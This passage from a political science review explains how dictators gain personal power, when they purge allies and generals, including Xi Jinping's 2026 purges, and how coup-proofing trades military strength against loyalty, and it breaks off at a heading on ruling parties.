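Svolik's model focuses on the interaction between the leader and the coalition. Members of a real coalition must also agree among themselves before they can threaten anyone, and Geddes and colleagues think their ability to agree largely determines how much power the leader can take. Geddes and colleagues open their argument with Uzbekistan.

Islam Karimov had no power base of his own when he became head of the Communist Party in Soviet Uzbekistan. He was backed by the country's regional clans, whose leaders distrusted one another and thought of him as their puppet. To keep the peace, he made his most eager rival prime minister and then vice-president. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Karimov banned the party and seized its assets, which weakened the legislature, where the vice-president's supporters dominated. He then abolished the vice-presidency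 and arrested some of his rival's allies, and the other clans did not defend them.

Most of the clans kept supporting Karimov even as he took over their powers, because he still let them run large parts of the economy. One clan controlled oil and gas, many of the bazaars and the cotton business, and another controlled much of the banking system. In 1998 Karimov dismissed Ismail Jurabekov, the leader of the most powerful clan, and many of Jurabekov's associates. A few months later Karimov narrowly survived an assassination attempt that people attributed to Jurabekov, and he promptly gave Jurabekov his job back. No other clan made a threat that Karimov took so seriously. In 2004 he dismissed Jurabekov permanently, and the circle of people who profited from the regime shrank to little more than Karimov's own family.

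Geddes and colleagues argue that a leader who can bargain with each faction separately can make them compete. Suppose he needs the support of two of three factions to survive. A faction that demands a large share risks losing its place to the one left out, so each settles for less. When he expels one, the others have more to gain from taking its ministries and businesses than from defending it. They argue that a united army or party, by contrast, can bargain like a trade union and get its members more than they could by negotiating alone.

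Division also makes insiders' threats to remove the leader less believable. A faction that plots alone will probably fail, and if it seeks partners, one of them may inform him. Insiders who can't replace him must choose between the share he offers and exclusion from the regime, which may mean prison or death, so they can be better off accepting even a very small share. This is why people who once outranked a dictator may keep serving him after he has taken most of what they had.

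The researchers tested the argument on 280 dictatorships. They had no direct measure of unity, so they used signs of it from before the seizure of power. They expected a party that had already fought elections or a revolution to be more disciplined than one the dictator created afterwards. For armies, they looked at the rank of the first dictator in regimes that began with a coup. In a disciplined army, junior officers who stage a coup usually hand the leadership to a senior officer, because other senior officers would not obey a captain. If a captain or a sergeant keeps the job, as Gaddafi and Liberia's Samuel Doe did, the army was probably divided. The researchers also treated a popular uprising as a sign of a divided army, because they reasoned that a united one would have crushed the uprising or taken power itself.

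| What the first leader faced | Leaders who gained power within three years | Average gain after three years | Average gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party older than the regime | 32% | 0.053 | 0.089 |
| No such party | 47% | 0.098 | 0.163 |
| A less divided army | 38% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| A highly divided army | 54% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Leaders who faced a divided army or had no older party to deal with gained nearly twice as much on the 0-to-1 personalism index as other leaders, and the gap was still there after ten years.

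Some of that gap may come from the way the index works. A leader's score rises if he creates a new party, and a leader who inherits a working party has less reason to create one. The score also rises when a leader promotes loyal officers. A captain who seizes power can hardly command the army without replacing some of the colonels and generals above him, so his score is likely to rise even if his fellow plotters are united. On the other hand, the rank test puts divided armies led by a general in the "less divided" group, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

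The Uzbek clans were unarmed as well as divided, which complicates the comparison with a junta. When Karimov began his rule, Russian officers controlled both the troops and the KGB in Uzbekistan, and no clan had a militia. Members of a junta have soldiers behind them. They may be as suspicious of each other as the clan leaders were, but any one of them might be able to do what only Jurabekov could credibly threaten in Uzbekistan.

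### When everyone waits for someone else

Even many powerful and like-minded allies may fail to restrain a leader, because resistance benefits all of them while the risk falls on whoever acts. A general who stops the leader from taking over the security police makes the whole inner circle safer, but if he tries and fails, he may be the only one who goes to prison. Each ally would therefore prefer that someone else act, and when several others could, each can persuade himself that somebody will.

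Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that n allies each have the power to stop the leader alone. Doing so costs the person who acts c, and everyone gains b if at least one of them does it. If the allies cannot coordinate and all behave alike, then for two or more allies

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose the harm an ally suffers by acting against the leader is half as large as the benefit he gets if the leader is stopped. A single ally will always act, because he has nobody to wait for. With two allies, there is a 25% chance that neither acts. The chance that nobody acts rises to about 35% with three allies and about 46% with ten. Adding strong allies therefore makes the leader less likely to be stopped, even though each of them wants to stop him and could do it alone.

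The formula makes a strong assumption that one person can stop the leader. Many coups need several commanders, and then a larger coalition may help by supplying enough troops. The allies can also talk to each other, although this is dangerous in a dictatorship. The formula fits best where one minister or general could block a decision by refusing to cooperate.

Records of coup attempts since 1946 are broadly consistent with this kind of free riding, in which each group leaves the job of removing the leader to the other. Officers make fewer attempts to replace the leader while keeping the regime when the ruling party is stronger, and the estimated probability of such an attempt falls almost to zero when the party is very strong. Party officials likewise make fewer of these attempts when the army is stronger.

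Insiders with a secure share of power have less reason to rebel, which could produce the same pattern. The estimates allow for this by treating some years without a coup attempt as years in which nobody wanted one, but no statistical method can determine the motives of officers who did not rebel. Insiders also resist by delaying orders and withholding information, most of which leaves no trace.

Factional distrust is harder to rule out. An officer may hold back because he expects the party to act, or because he fears that it will side with the leader against him. Comparing armies by their use of armoured vehicles partly separates these two explanations. An army that relies heavily on such vehicles has more trouble staging a coup, because they are slow to deploy, awkward in city streets and hard to move unnoticed. If party officials normally leave resistance to the officers, they should become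 more active when a coup is harder for the army. Consistent with this, a rise of one standard deviation in the army's mechanization is associated with a 12% increase in the likelihood of a coup attempt by party officials. Distrust does not obviously explain this, because mechanization may hinder an army's own coup without making it worse at defending the leader against someone else's.

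## Whom do new dictators purge, and when can they do it safely?

A purge can make a leader safer in the long run, but it can also provoke a coup at once. Until his replacement has taken control of the troops, a dismissed general's old subordinates may still obey him. In October 1999 the prime minister of Pakistan, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to take orders from the new chief, and within 17 hours the army had occupied the main government buildings and arrested Sharif. In July 2023 President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tiani, who overthrew him two days later (Baturo and Olar, 2026, *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*). Sharif and Bazoum had both won elections, but a dictator who dismisses a powerful officer runs the same risk.

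### When rivals are too weak to strike back

In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) argues that dictators purge when their officers are temporarily too weak to respond. Many scholars expect purges when the threat of a coup is high, because dictators then have most to fear, but Sudduth objects that this is when a purge is most likely to backfire.

In her model, p₁ is the chance that a coup would succeed now, and p₂ is the chance that it would succeed later if the dictator left the officers alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). The officers can see the purge happening, and they put up with it as long as waiting is no worse than striking now:

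p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁

The largest purge the officers will tolerate is therefore c = p₂/p₁ − 1. Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of succeeding today and a 50% chance next year. The dictator can purge until next year's chance is also 20%, and the officers gain nothing by acting today. If today's chance is already 50%, even a small purge would leave them weaker next year, so they would strike at once.

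A purge benefits the dictator because he has to buy the officers' loyalty next year, and weaker officers will accept less. If taking power by force is worth 80% of the state's resources, with the rest lost in the fighting, he must offer 40% to officers who have a 50% chance of success. If the purge cuts that chance to 20%, he need offer only 16%. He purges if this saving is larger than what he loses by carrying out the purge.

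Unlike Svolik's theory, this one does not depend on secrecy, so it can explain public purges. In 2013, for example, Kim Jong Un dismissed his powerful uncle, Jang Song Thaek, in front of a party meeting. But the model has only two periods, which may make the officers' patience look more sensible than it is. In a longer contest, they would have to consider that the dictator might purge again before they recovered.

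A successful coup should create the weakness Sudduth describes. It shows that enough armed men support the new leader to overthrow a government, so an officer who dislikes him will doubt that others would join a second coup. After a few years, nobody can assume that the leader's original backers are still loyal, so plotting becomes easier.

Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She used news reports and histories to identify the years in which a leader dismissed, replaced or demoted officers or security chiefs who might threaten him. She left out dismissals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had fought against the leader's own coup. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years in her data. Her estimates imply the following odds for leaders who took power in a coup, relative to otherwise similar leaders who did not.

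| Year in office | Odds of purging the military | Odds of losing power in a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times as high | 0.3 times as high |
| 5 | 1.6 times as high | 0.9 times as high |
| 10 | 1.2 times as high | 1.4 times as high |

The difference in purges is statistically clear for about five years, but the protection from coups is clear for only about two. Londregan and Poole found in 1990 that a successful coup raises a country's risk of another for up to six years. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) contrasts this with Sudduth's result, but the two findings may both be right if a new leader is briefly safer in a country that remains prone to coups.

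Sudduth also estimated each leader's risk of a coup in each year. Leaders purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the risk was low by their own country's standards. Each percentage-point drop in risk was associated with about 11% higher odds of a purge. This is weaker evidence because nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly. She estimated it from factors such as the military budget and whether the leader had survived a failed coup, and these may affect purges in other ways. For instance, a leader who has just survived a coup attempt has new enemies to punish. Sudduth had argued in her doctoral thesis, Koga (2013), *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, that failed coups also leave insiders temporarily too weak to resist. That fits the jump in personalism scores that Timoneda and colleagues found after failed coups.

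### Fellow plotters

A new dictator's fellow plotters have shown that they are willing to overthrow a ruler, and they have a strong claim to share power. But the dictator needs people who can command soldiers and police to protect the regime from protests and foreign enemies, and removing them weakens that protection.

To study how dictators weigh these considerations, Goldring and Matthews collected data on 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, mostly juntas, whose leaders had come to power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They classed a member as a key plotter if he had played a major part in planning or carrying out the coup. They recorded a purge only if the dictator expelled a member from the ruling body and every other powerful post. Dictators purged 31 of the 289 members, or 11%.

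| | Military and security figures | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Key plotters | 14 of 82 purged (17%) | 1 of 9 purged (11%) |
| Other members | 4 of 114 purged (4%) | 12 of 84 purged (14%) |

Among military and security figures, key plotters were almost five times as likely to be purged as those who had not been key plotters. The gap was even wider after adjusting for differences between leaders, years and individual careers. In any one year, a key plotter from these services had an estimated 6.4% chance of being purged, compared with 0.5% for colleagues who had not been key plotters. For civilians outside the plot the figure was 4.9%, which supports the idea that dictators find civilians easier to remove. But only 18 military and security figures were purged, and the ruling bodies were not a random sample, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

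They expected civilian plotters to be in the most danger, because such people are threatening but command no troops. The data did not support this. Eight of the nine escaped a purge, though nine people are too few to settle the question. Five of the eight belonged to the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia, where civilians had largely carried out the coup. Another, Babrak Karmal of Afghanistan, lost his seat on the Politburo and went to Prague as ambassador, but stayed on the party's Central Committee and so did not count as purged.

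The most prominent coup leaders are also not always the most dangerous to a new dictator. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who took power in Iraq in 1968, removed the two generals who had led the coup with him. Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, forced al-Bakr to resign in 1979.

### Prison, exile and return

Leaders are more likely to purge a regime's founding members than those who joined later, even in regimes that did not begin with a coup. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020. Leaders purged 32% of the founding members and 11% of the later ones. They also treated the two groups very differently afterwards.

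| Fate after the purge | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 |

The two researchers argue that a leader who has removed a powerful rival is often safest imprisoning him. A rival who stays free can plot. President Agostinho Neto of Angola dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but did not lock him up. About six months later, Alves launched a coup that failed only because Cuban troops intervened. An exile can stir up opposition from abroad, as Trotsky did. Executions may frighten the survivors into acting first. By one estimate, Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. In 1979, a nephew who feared he would be next overthrew him.

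These cases make the argument plausible, but the data cover only what leaders chose to do, not whether those who jailed their rivals lasted longer. The researchers also found little evidence that founding members' extra risk was greatest in their early years, as Sudduth's theory might suggest. This is only weak evidence against her theory, because most people in the sample belonged to regimes that did not begin with a coup.

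Prison also lets a leader change his mind. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a court sentenced the foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death in 1977. Mobutu Sese Seko commuted the sentence and by 1979 had made him foreign minister again. Mobutu reshuffled his cabinet some 60 times. Even a disgraced minister had a reason to stay loyal, because ministers knew they might return to office however corrupt or incompetent they had been.

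### Do purges make a leader safer?

Goldring and Matthews cite initial evidence that purges help dictators stay in power longer, but two larger studies suggest the opposite. In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) examined 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004 and found that successful coups were more likely where there were more purges. But including purges only modestly improves predictions of coups. Without data on purges or elected legislatures, Bove and Rivera's model ranks a coup year above a year without one about 75% of the time, and adding purges raises this to 78%.

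Some of that link may exist because coups lead to purges. If an officer seizes power in March and purges his rivals in June, the data show a coup and a purge in the same year, which is the pattern Sudduth's theory predicts. Bove and Rivera checked for this by looking at purges in earlier years. Purges did not clearly predict coups one year later, but they did predict coups two and three years later. This fits their view that purges frighten the remaining insiders into plotting, although it does not explain why the effect takes so long.

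Baturo and Olar compared dismissals with reshuffles, in which a leader moves officials to other posts but keeps them in the ruling group. A reshuffle breaks up an official's network of supporters but leaves him with a stake in the regime. Between 1994 and 2020, for example, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police, and seven moved on to other senior posts or ambassadorships.

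The two researchers used cabinet records for 402 autocratic leaders from 1967 to 2020. As the share of ministers dismissed in a year went from its lowest to its highest value, the leader's estimated risk of losing office the following year rose from 6.5% to 23.5%. The same increase in the share reshuffled lowered the risk from 12% to 4%. Changes are typically smaller than this. Dismissing an extra tenth of the cabinet raised the odds of losing office by about 17%, and reshuffling an extra tenth lowered them by about 14%. Dismissals were also associated with more coup attempts and lower national income.

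Their way of counting reshuffles could exaggerate the benefit. If a minister left the cabinet and later returned, they generally recorded his departure as a reshuffle, so Nguza's arrest and death sentence would count as one. Leaders who stay in power longer have more time to bring ministers back, so this is another case of immortal time bias. They repeated the analysis counting all such departures as dismissals, and their main results held.

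Leaders may dismiss more ministers because they are already failing, and this is harder to rule out. Baturo and Olar controlled for protests, failed coups and economic growth, but a leader may see trouble coming before it shows up in the data. They also found that reshuffles had no clear effect on coup attempts, so if reshuffles do keep leaders in power, it is uncertain how.

Much of the disagreement about purges comes from researchers counting different things.

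| Study | What counts | Link with losing power |
|---|---|---|
| Sudduth | Removing or demoting suspect officers and security chiefs | No clear link with successful coups |
| Bove and Rivera | Jailing or killing opponents, inside or outside the regime | More successful coups |
| Baturo and Olar | Ministers leaving the cabinet for good, including some who retire or die | More coup attempts and a higher risk of losing office |

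Jailing an opposition leader raises only Bove and Rivera's count, while retiring three elderly ministers raises only Baturo and Olar's. In *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, Matthews proposes recording how far a leader demotes or expels a rival separately from any punishment that follows, which would make the studies easier to compare.

Sudduth's result also conflicts less with the others than it seems to. In her data, leaders who purged had odds of losing power in a coup about 50% higher than those who did not, but the margin of error runs from a fifth lower to nearly three times as high. If leaders mostly purge when they can get away with it, as her theory suggests, the record will make purges look safer than they would be at a random moment. Leaders who purge out of desperation make purges look more dangerous, and the seven in Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's study who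 began by purging only officers may have been among them.

Timing also explains part of the disagreement. Baturo and Olar found that dismissals no longer harmed leaders after a failed coup. But none of these researchers tested whether a purge is safer in the first two years after a successful coup than in, say, the sixth, which would be the most direct test of whether Sudduth's window protects leaders. The evidence so far suggests that a purge can help a leader when rivals have just lost a fight, and that frequent dismissals at other times probably weaken the leader.

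### China's generals

Xi Jinping has removed most of China's top military leadership without provoking any known coup attempt. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members, including Xi, when his third term began in 2022. In January 2026 the government ordered an investigation into two of them, Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia, who was the country's most senior general and a member of the Politburo (The News International, *China removes top generals from Military Commission*, 2026). On 28 August both men lost their seats on the state commission, which had only two active members left (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). These were Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who had led the purges. By mid-November Zhang Shengmin had joined the Politburo (Mark Antonio Wright, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*, 2026).

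The removals reach well below the commission. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, cites a February 2026 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that more than 100 senior commanders had probably been purged since 2022. Six generals lost their seats in the national legislature in June, Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, and with them their legal protection from arrest. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts another 33 expulsions from the Communist Party on 29 October.

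Xi's motives are mostly guesswork. The authorities accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of serious violations of discipline and law, a phrase that can refer to corruption or disloyalty. The corruption may be real, and Xi may also have used it as grounds to remove men he distrusted. No reliable public evidence shows that either general was planning a coup.

A recent coup cannot explain the timing, because Xi rose through the party and had led it for about a decade by 2022. Sudduth's broader argument may still apply if Xi judged that his generals were unusually weak and that he could remove them safely. The lack of visible resistance suggests that they were weak. But a leader who feared a plot might have removed the same people, so we cannot tell from the purge whether Xi felt secure or threatened.

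Xi's treatment of earlier rivals fits the preference for prison. Goldring and Matthews, in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, note that he jailed Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, and Zhou Yongkang, a former head of domestic security. General Xu Caihou, a former vice-chairman of the military commission, died of cancer during legal proceedings.

In August 2026, newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An acting commander has good reason to please the leader who can confirm him. But he may have little control over his troops, and according to Sudduth, a purge protects a leader only once loyal replacements control their units.

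## How do rulers protect themselves from their own armies, and at what cost?

A leader who has replaced his generals still depends on the new ones, and an army strong enough to defend his regime is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In Uganda, Milton Obote came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him to limit his influence, but Amin overthrew him in 1971.

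Rulers protect themselves through coup-proofing, which means taking measures that make a coup harder. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, uses the term only for steps that reduce the army's ability to organize a coup. She treats money and privileges for officers separately, because a richer army may be more content but is also better equipped to seize power.

### How each method blocks a coup

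Plotters have to recruit other officers, keep the plan secret, bring troops who will follow them, capture the leader and stop the rest of the armed forces from fighting back.

Rulers who promote officers for loyalty or kinship make it harder for plotters to recruit them. An officer from the ruler's family, tribe or sect would probably lose his privileges if the ruler fell, so he has less reason to join a plot. Saddam Hussein drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security services, and apartheid South Africa let only whites serve in combat roles. Relatives can still be dangerous. In Oman, the ruler's son overthrew him, and in Equatorial Guinea, the ruler's nephew did.

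Rotating officers weakens the tie between commanders and troops. A colonel who moves to a new regiment every year has little time to learn which of his captains would follow him in a coup. Gaddafi rotated his officers often and also restricted joint training, which gave commanders in different branches fewer chances to get to know and trust each other.

Overlapping secret services make plots harder to hide. Any officer the plotters approach might be an informer, and if several agencies watch both the army and each other, the head of one cannot easily plot unnoticed.

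A personal guard makes the leader harder to capture. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, links presidential guards to a lower chance of capture and finds that coups were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader. But the guard itself is in the best position to seize him, as Bazoum's did in Niger. Burkina Faso's guard detained the interim president in 2015, although that coup collapsed within about a week, after army units marched on the capital.

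Some rulers keep rival armed units outside the army's chain of command, such as a militia or a militarized police force. Plotters may have to fight these units even after taking the palace. This method is called counterbalancing, and researchers have studied it more closely than the other methods.

A foreign protector can send troops, as Guinea did for Siaka Stevens, or help a ruler build his own defences. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, examined every dictatorship that had a great-power patron between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk that a regime would collapse, while American, French and British sponsorship made no clear difference. Casey attributes this to the effective methods of coup prevention that the Soviet Union, unlike the Western powers, imposed on its clients. The Soviet Union may also have favoured regimes with disciplined parties, which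 would have lasted longer anyway. A patron can also withdraw its support. Afghanistan's communist government fell in 1992, months after its Soviet aid stopped.

### Do rival forces prevent coups?

Counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not make them less common, according to *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018). For the book that followed, De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, De Bruin, 2021).

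She also studied 16 coup attempts in detail, 12 of which failed, to find out how rival forces defeat coups. The willingness of some forces to fight the plotters mattered more than any difficulty commanders of separate forces had in meeting to plot together. A militia that owes its existence to the ruler expects a new military government to disband or shrink it, and the plotters cannot credibly promise to leave it alone.

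Other studies have reached different results. Among those Sudduth reviews, Jonathan Powell's 2012 study found fewer coup attempts, and fewer successes, where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but the number of separate forces made no difference. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found in 2015 that attempts were rarest at moderate levels of counterbalancing, and that counterbalancing had no effect on whether they succeeded. Some forces included in a country's total cannot defend the palace, such as a border force hundreds of miles away. De Bruin tried to count only forces that could act as counterweights, which may explain why she found an effect on success.

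Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, is more sceptical about coup-proofing in general. Coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but the risk that a ruler would fall to one at some point during his time in office stayed the same, even in coup-proofed autocracies. Plotters tended to strike either just after a change of leader or when a leader had ruled so long that people expected him to go soon. A ruler may therefore be well protected in the middle of his rule but have little protection at the start and end.

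Creating a new force to counterbalance the army is itself dangerous, because regular officers may resent losing money and status to it. De Bruin found that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates such a force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that the increase came from popular militias and intelligence services. Presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically clear effect, which could mean that they are safer or that there is too little data to tell.

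De Bruin's four case histories fit this only partly. Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up militarized police and survived, while Modibo Keita of Mali created a militia and fell in 1968. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who fell in 1966, had created a presidential guard. She also acknowledges that she cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

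Timing could matter as much as the type of force. Stevens, for instance, proposed his paramilitary unit when the officers most likely to object had just lost. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines timing, starting from the idea that rulers can split their forces safely only at the right moment.

### How deep is the dilemma?

The usual argument is that a ruler who faces a worse outside threat needs a stronger army, which raises the danger of a coup. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) objects that a general who seizes power inherits the threat, so he has to defeat first the ruler and then the enemy.

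In their model, an army's strength s is the general's competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him. Its chance of beating an opponent of strength x is s / (s + x). The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of T. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. If he loses to either opponent, he gets nothing. He stages a coup when

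[s / (s + 1)] × [s / (s + T)] − c > b × [s / (s + T)]

The left side is the chance of winning both fights, minus the cost of the coup. The right side is the value of staying loyal, which he gets only if he defeats the threat. The results below use b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, values from McMahon and Slantchev's own illustrations.

| Army's strength | Outside threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
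|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyalty |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

A stronger army is dangerous to the ruler only when the threat is small. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always set the army's resources at a level that keeps the general loyal, though the army may then be too weak to meet the threat.

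A ruler cannot easily judge how strong to make his army when only the army knows how serious the threat is. If he gives it a strength of 2 and the threat turns out to be 4, the army has only a one-in-three chance of winning. If he gives it a strength of 4 and the threat is only 1, he faces a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, causes military disloyalty.

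They cite two studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, when both sides can see the danger. This is consistent with their theory, but it could also be because soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot. The theory has more trouble explaining Mali, where officers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters, who took over the north within weeks. The officers blamed Touré for the army's defeats. In the model, changing the ruler doesn't help the army fight, so a general never stages a coup for that reason.

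McMahon and Slantchev also question the loyalty-competence trade-off, the idea that rulers prefer loyal subordinates to able ones. Egorov and Sonin argued in 2011 that able ministers are more likely to betray a ruler because they are better at judging when betrayal would benefit them. McMahon and Slantchev reply that a ruler should hire the ablest general and give him fewer resources, since the ruler has to pay for tanks but not for talent.

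The conclusion depends on defining a general's strength as his competence multiplied by his resources, which means a ruler can exactly cancel a general's extra ability by giving him less equipment. But some abilities, such as winning the trust of other officers, are more useful in a plot than in a war, and reducing a general's equipment does little to offset them.

### Five costs of relying on people

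A ruler who relies on human forces faces five main problems: weaker armies, poor information, a higher risk of civil war, the expense of pay and privileges, and the chance that soldiers will refuse his orders. All of them arise because soldiers and agents have their own interests, so a ruler might be drawn to automated forces.

Coup-proofing weakens armies because most measures that prevent coups also make it harder to fight. Officers who rise through loyalty may never learn to lead, and units that never train together cannot coordinate an attack. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, adds that the rival forces rulers create to counter the regular army take money and equipment from it. Pilster and Böhmelt compared attackers and defenders in military engagements between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to the defender,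 the more soldiers it lost for each defender it killed.

Countries that fear coups may also be poorer or have worse armies to begin with. Caitlin Talmadge partly avoids this problem in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) by following changes within the same army. For much of the war with Iran, Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, limited their training and restricted communication between commanders, and his army performed badly. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave some units realistic training, competent commanders and more freedom to act. In 1988 those units retook the Faw peninsula in about two days. Iraq had not become richer or more democratic in the meantime, so the change in military practice is a convincing explanation. However, Iraq also had more equipment by then, and Iran was exhausted. Saddam's decision to relax his controls when the state was in danger also fits McMahon and Slantchev's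 theory.

A ruler can make up for some of this weakness. Sudduth describes research by Cameron Brown and colleagues, covering 1970 to 2001, which found that coup-proofed regimes turn to alliances and weapons of mass destruction as substitutes for a good army.

Dividing the secret services leaves a ruler with poorer information. Agencies that compete for his favour have reason to withhold what they know from each other. If they recruit only from his own group, they also have few contacts among the people they are supposed to watch. Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that such services are more violent because they cannot identify the right targets, and because each agency wants to show its zeal. In Taiwan, violence fell in the 1950s as the government brought its competing agencies under unified control. In the Philippines, it rose as Ferdinand Marcos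 divided his security forces and filled them with loyalists, though a communist insurgency growing at the same time probably accounts for part of the rise. De Bruin nevertheless credits this research with showing that coup-proofing can encourage the repression of civilians.

On the other hand, a ruler with a single source of intelligence cannot check it. An army may exaggerate a threat to get a larger budget, and *Appendix C*, McMahon and Slantchev's online supplement, gives such misreporting as a reason for rulers to keep redundant intelligence services. Several agencies may therefore inform a ruler better about foreign enemies while making his domestic police less effective.

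Dividing the armed forces raises the risk of civil war because a coup attempt is more likely to become a long fight. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. Excluding rivals from the army has a similar effect. Philip Roessler found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa who excluded other ethnic groups faced fewer coup attempts, but those groups were more likely to rebel from outside. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* describes research by Theodore McLauchlin, who found that personalist rulers are especially prone to rebellions by breakaway parts of the army. Officers who cannot organize in the capital can still build a following in a distant garrison.

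Pay and privileges are the most predictable cost, but researchers disagree about what the money achieves. Sudduth cites Powell's 2012 study as evidence that better-funded armies are more likely to succeed in a coup, whereas McMahon and Slantchev say the study found no such effect. They point out that military budgets cover both salaries, which make officers more content, and weapons, which make them more capable.

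A ruler can also offer a share of power instead of money. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that this works unusually well in regimes that began as rebellions. Rebel leaders had to delegate to their commanders to win the war, and the two sides' long experience with each other makes later promises believable.

Even an army that would never stage a coup may refuse to fire on a crowd. During Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004, senior intelligence officers warned that the army and security services would defend civilians if interior ministry troops came to Kyiv. Egypt's army stood aside in 2011 while protesters forced Hosni Mubarak from office. Amegashie (2014), in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, shows that a ruler has to meet two separate conditions, one to prevent a coup and another to make soldiers fight for him. In simplified form, the army fights a popular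 revolt if

(reduction in the revolt's chance of success) × (what the army loses if the ruler falls) ≥ cost of fighting

Suppose an army loses 1 unit by fighting a revolt. A strong army that can reduce the revolt's chance of success from 80% to 30% will fight if it would lose at least 2 units from the ruler's fall. A weak army that can reduce the chance only to 60% will fight if it would lose at least 5. A ruler who faces constant unrest may therefore have to pay a weak army more than a strong one, even though the strong one is more useful to him.

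But a strong army may have less to lose if the ruler falls. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) argues that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. A new government needs professional soldiers, so a competent army can let the ruler fall and keep its position. Suppose that position is worth 10 to each army under the current ruler. A strong army would keep 9 under a new government, so saving the ruler is worth only 1 to it. With a 0.5 chance of success, it gains 0.5 on average, which is less than it would lose by fighting, so it doesn't fight. A weak army would keep only 2, so saving the ruler is worth 8 to it. Even with a 0.2 chance of success, it gains 1.6 on average, so it defends him. The ruler therefore has to choose between an army strong enough to save him that won't fight and a weaker one that will fight but may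 fail.

Paine finds one exception, when the rebels are radicals who would destroy the whole officer corps. The strong army would then lose all 10, and fighting gains it 5. McMahon and Slantchev's general is always in this position, because he gets nothing if the outside threat wins. Their finding that serious threats keep soldiers loyal is therefore most plausible when the threat comes from such radicals, and much less plausible when the opposition would leave the generals in their posts.

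## Can a ruling party hold its leader in check?

Between 1934 and 2000, eleven presidents in a row from Mexico's ruling party left office after a single six-year term, even though each had great control over the cabinet and could choose his successor. Guinea also had a ruling party, regular elections and a legislature that met twice a year, but its first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, ruled with few restraints until he died in 1984. Within days, the army seized power and dissolved the party.

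Party members can more easily restrain a leader if they know what he is doing and have someone to replace him. They also need a reason to take the risk, such as careers they would lose under one-man rule.

### What regular meetings reveal

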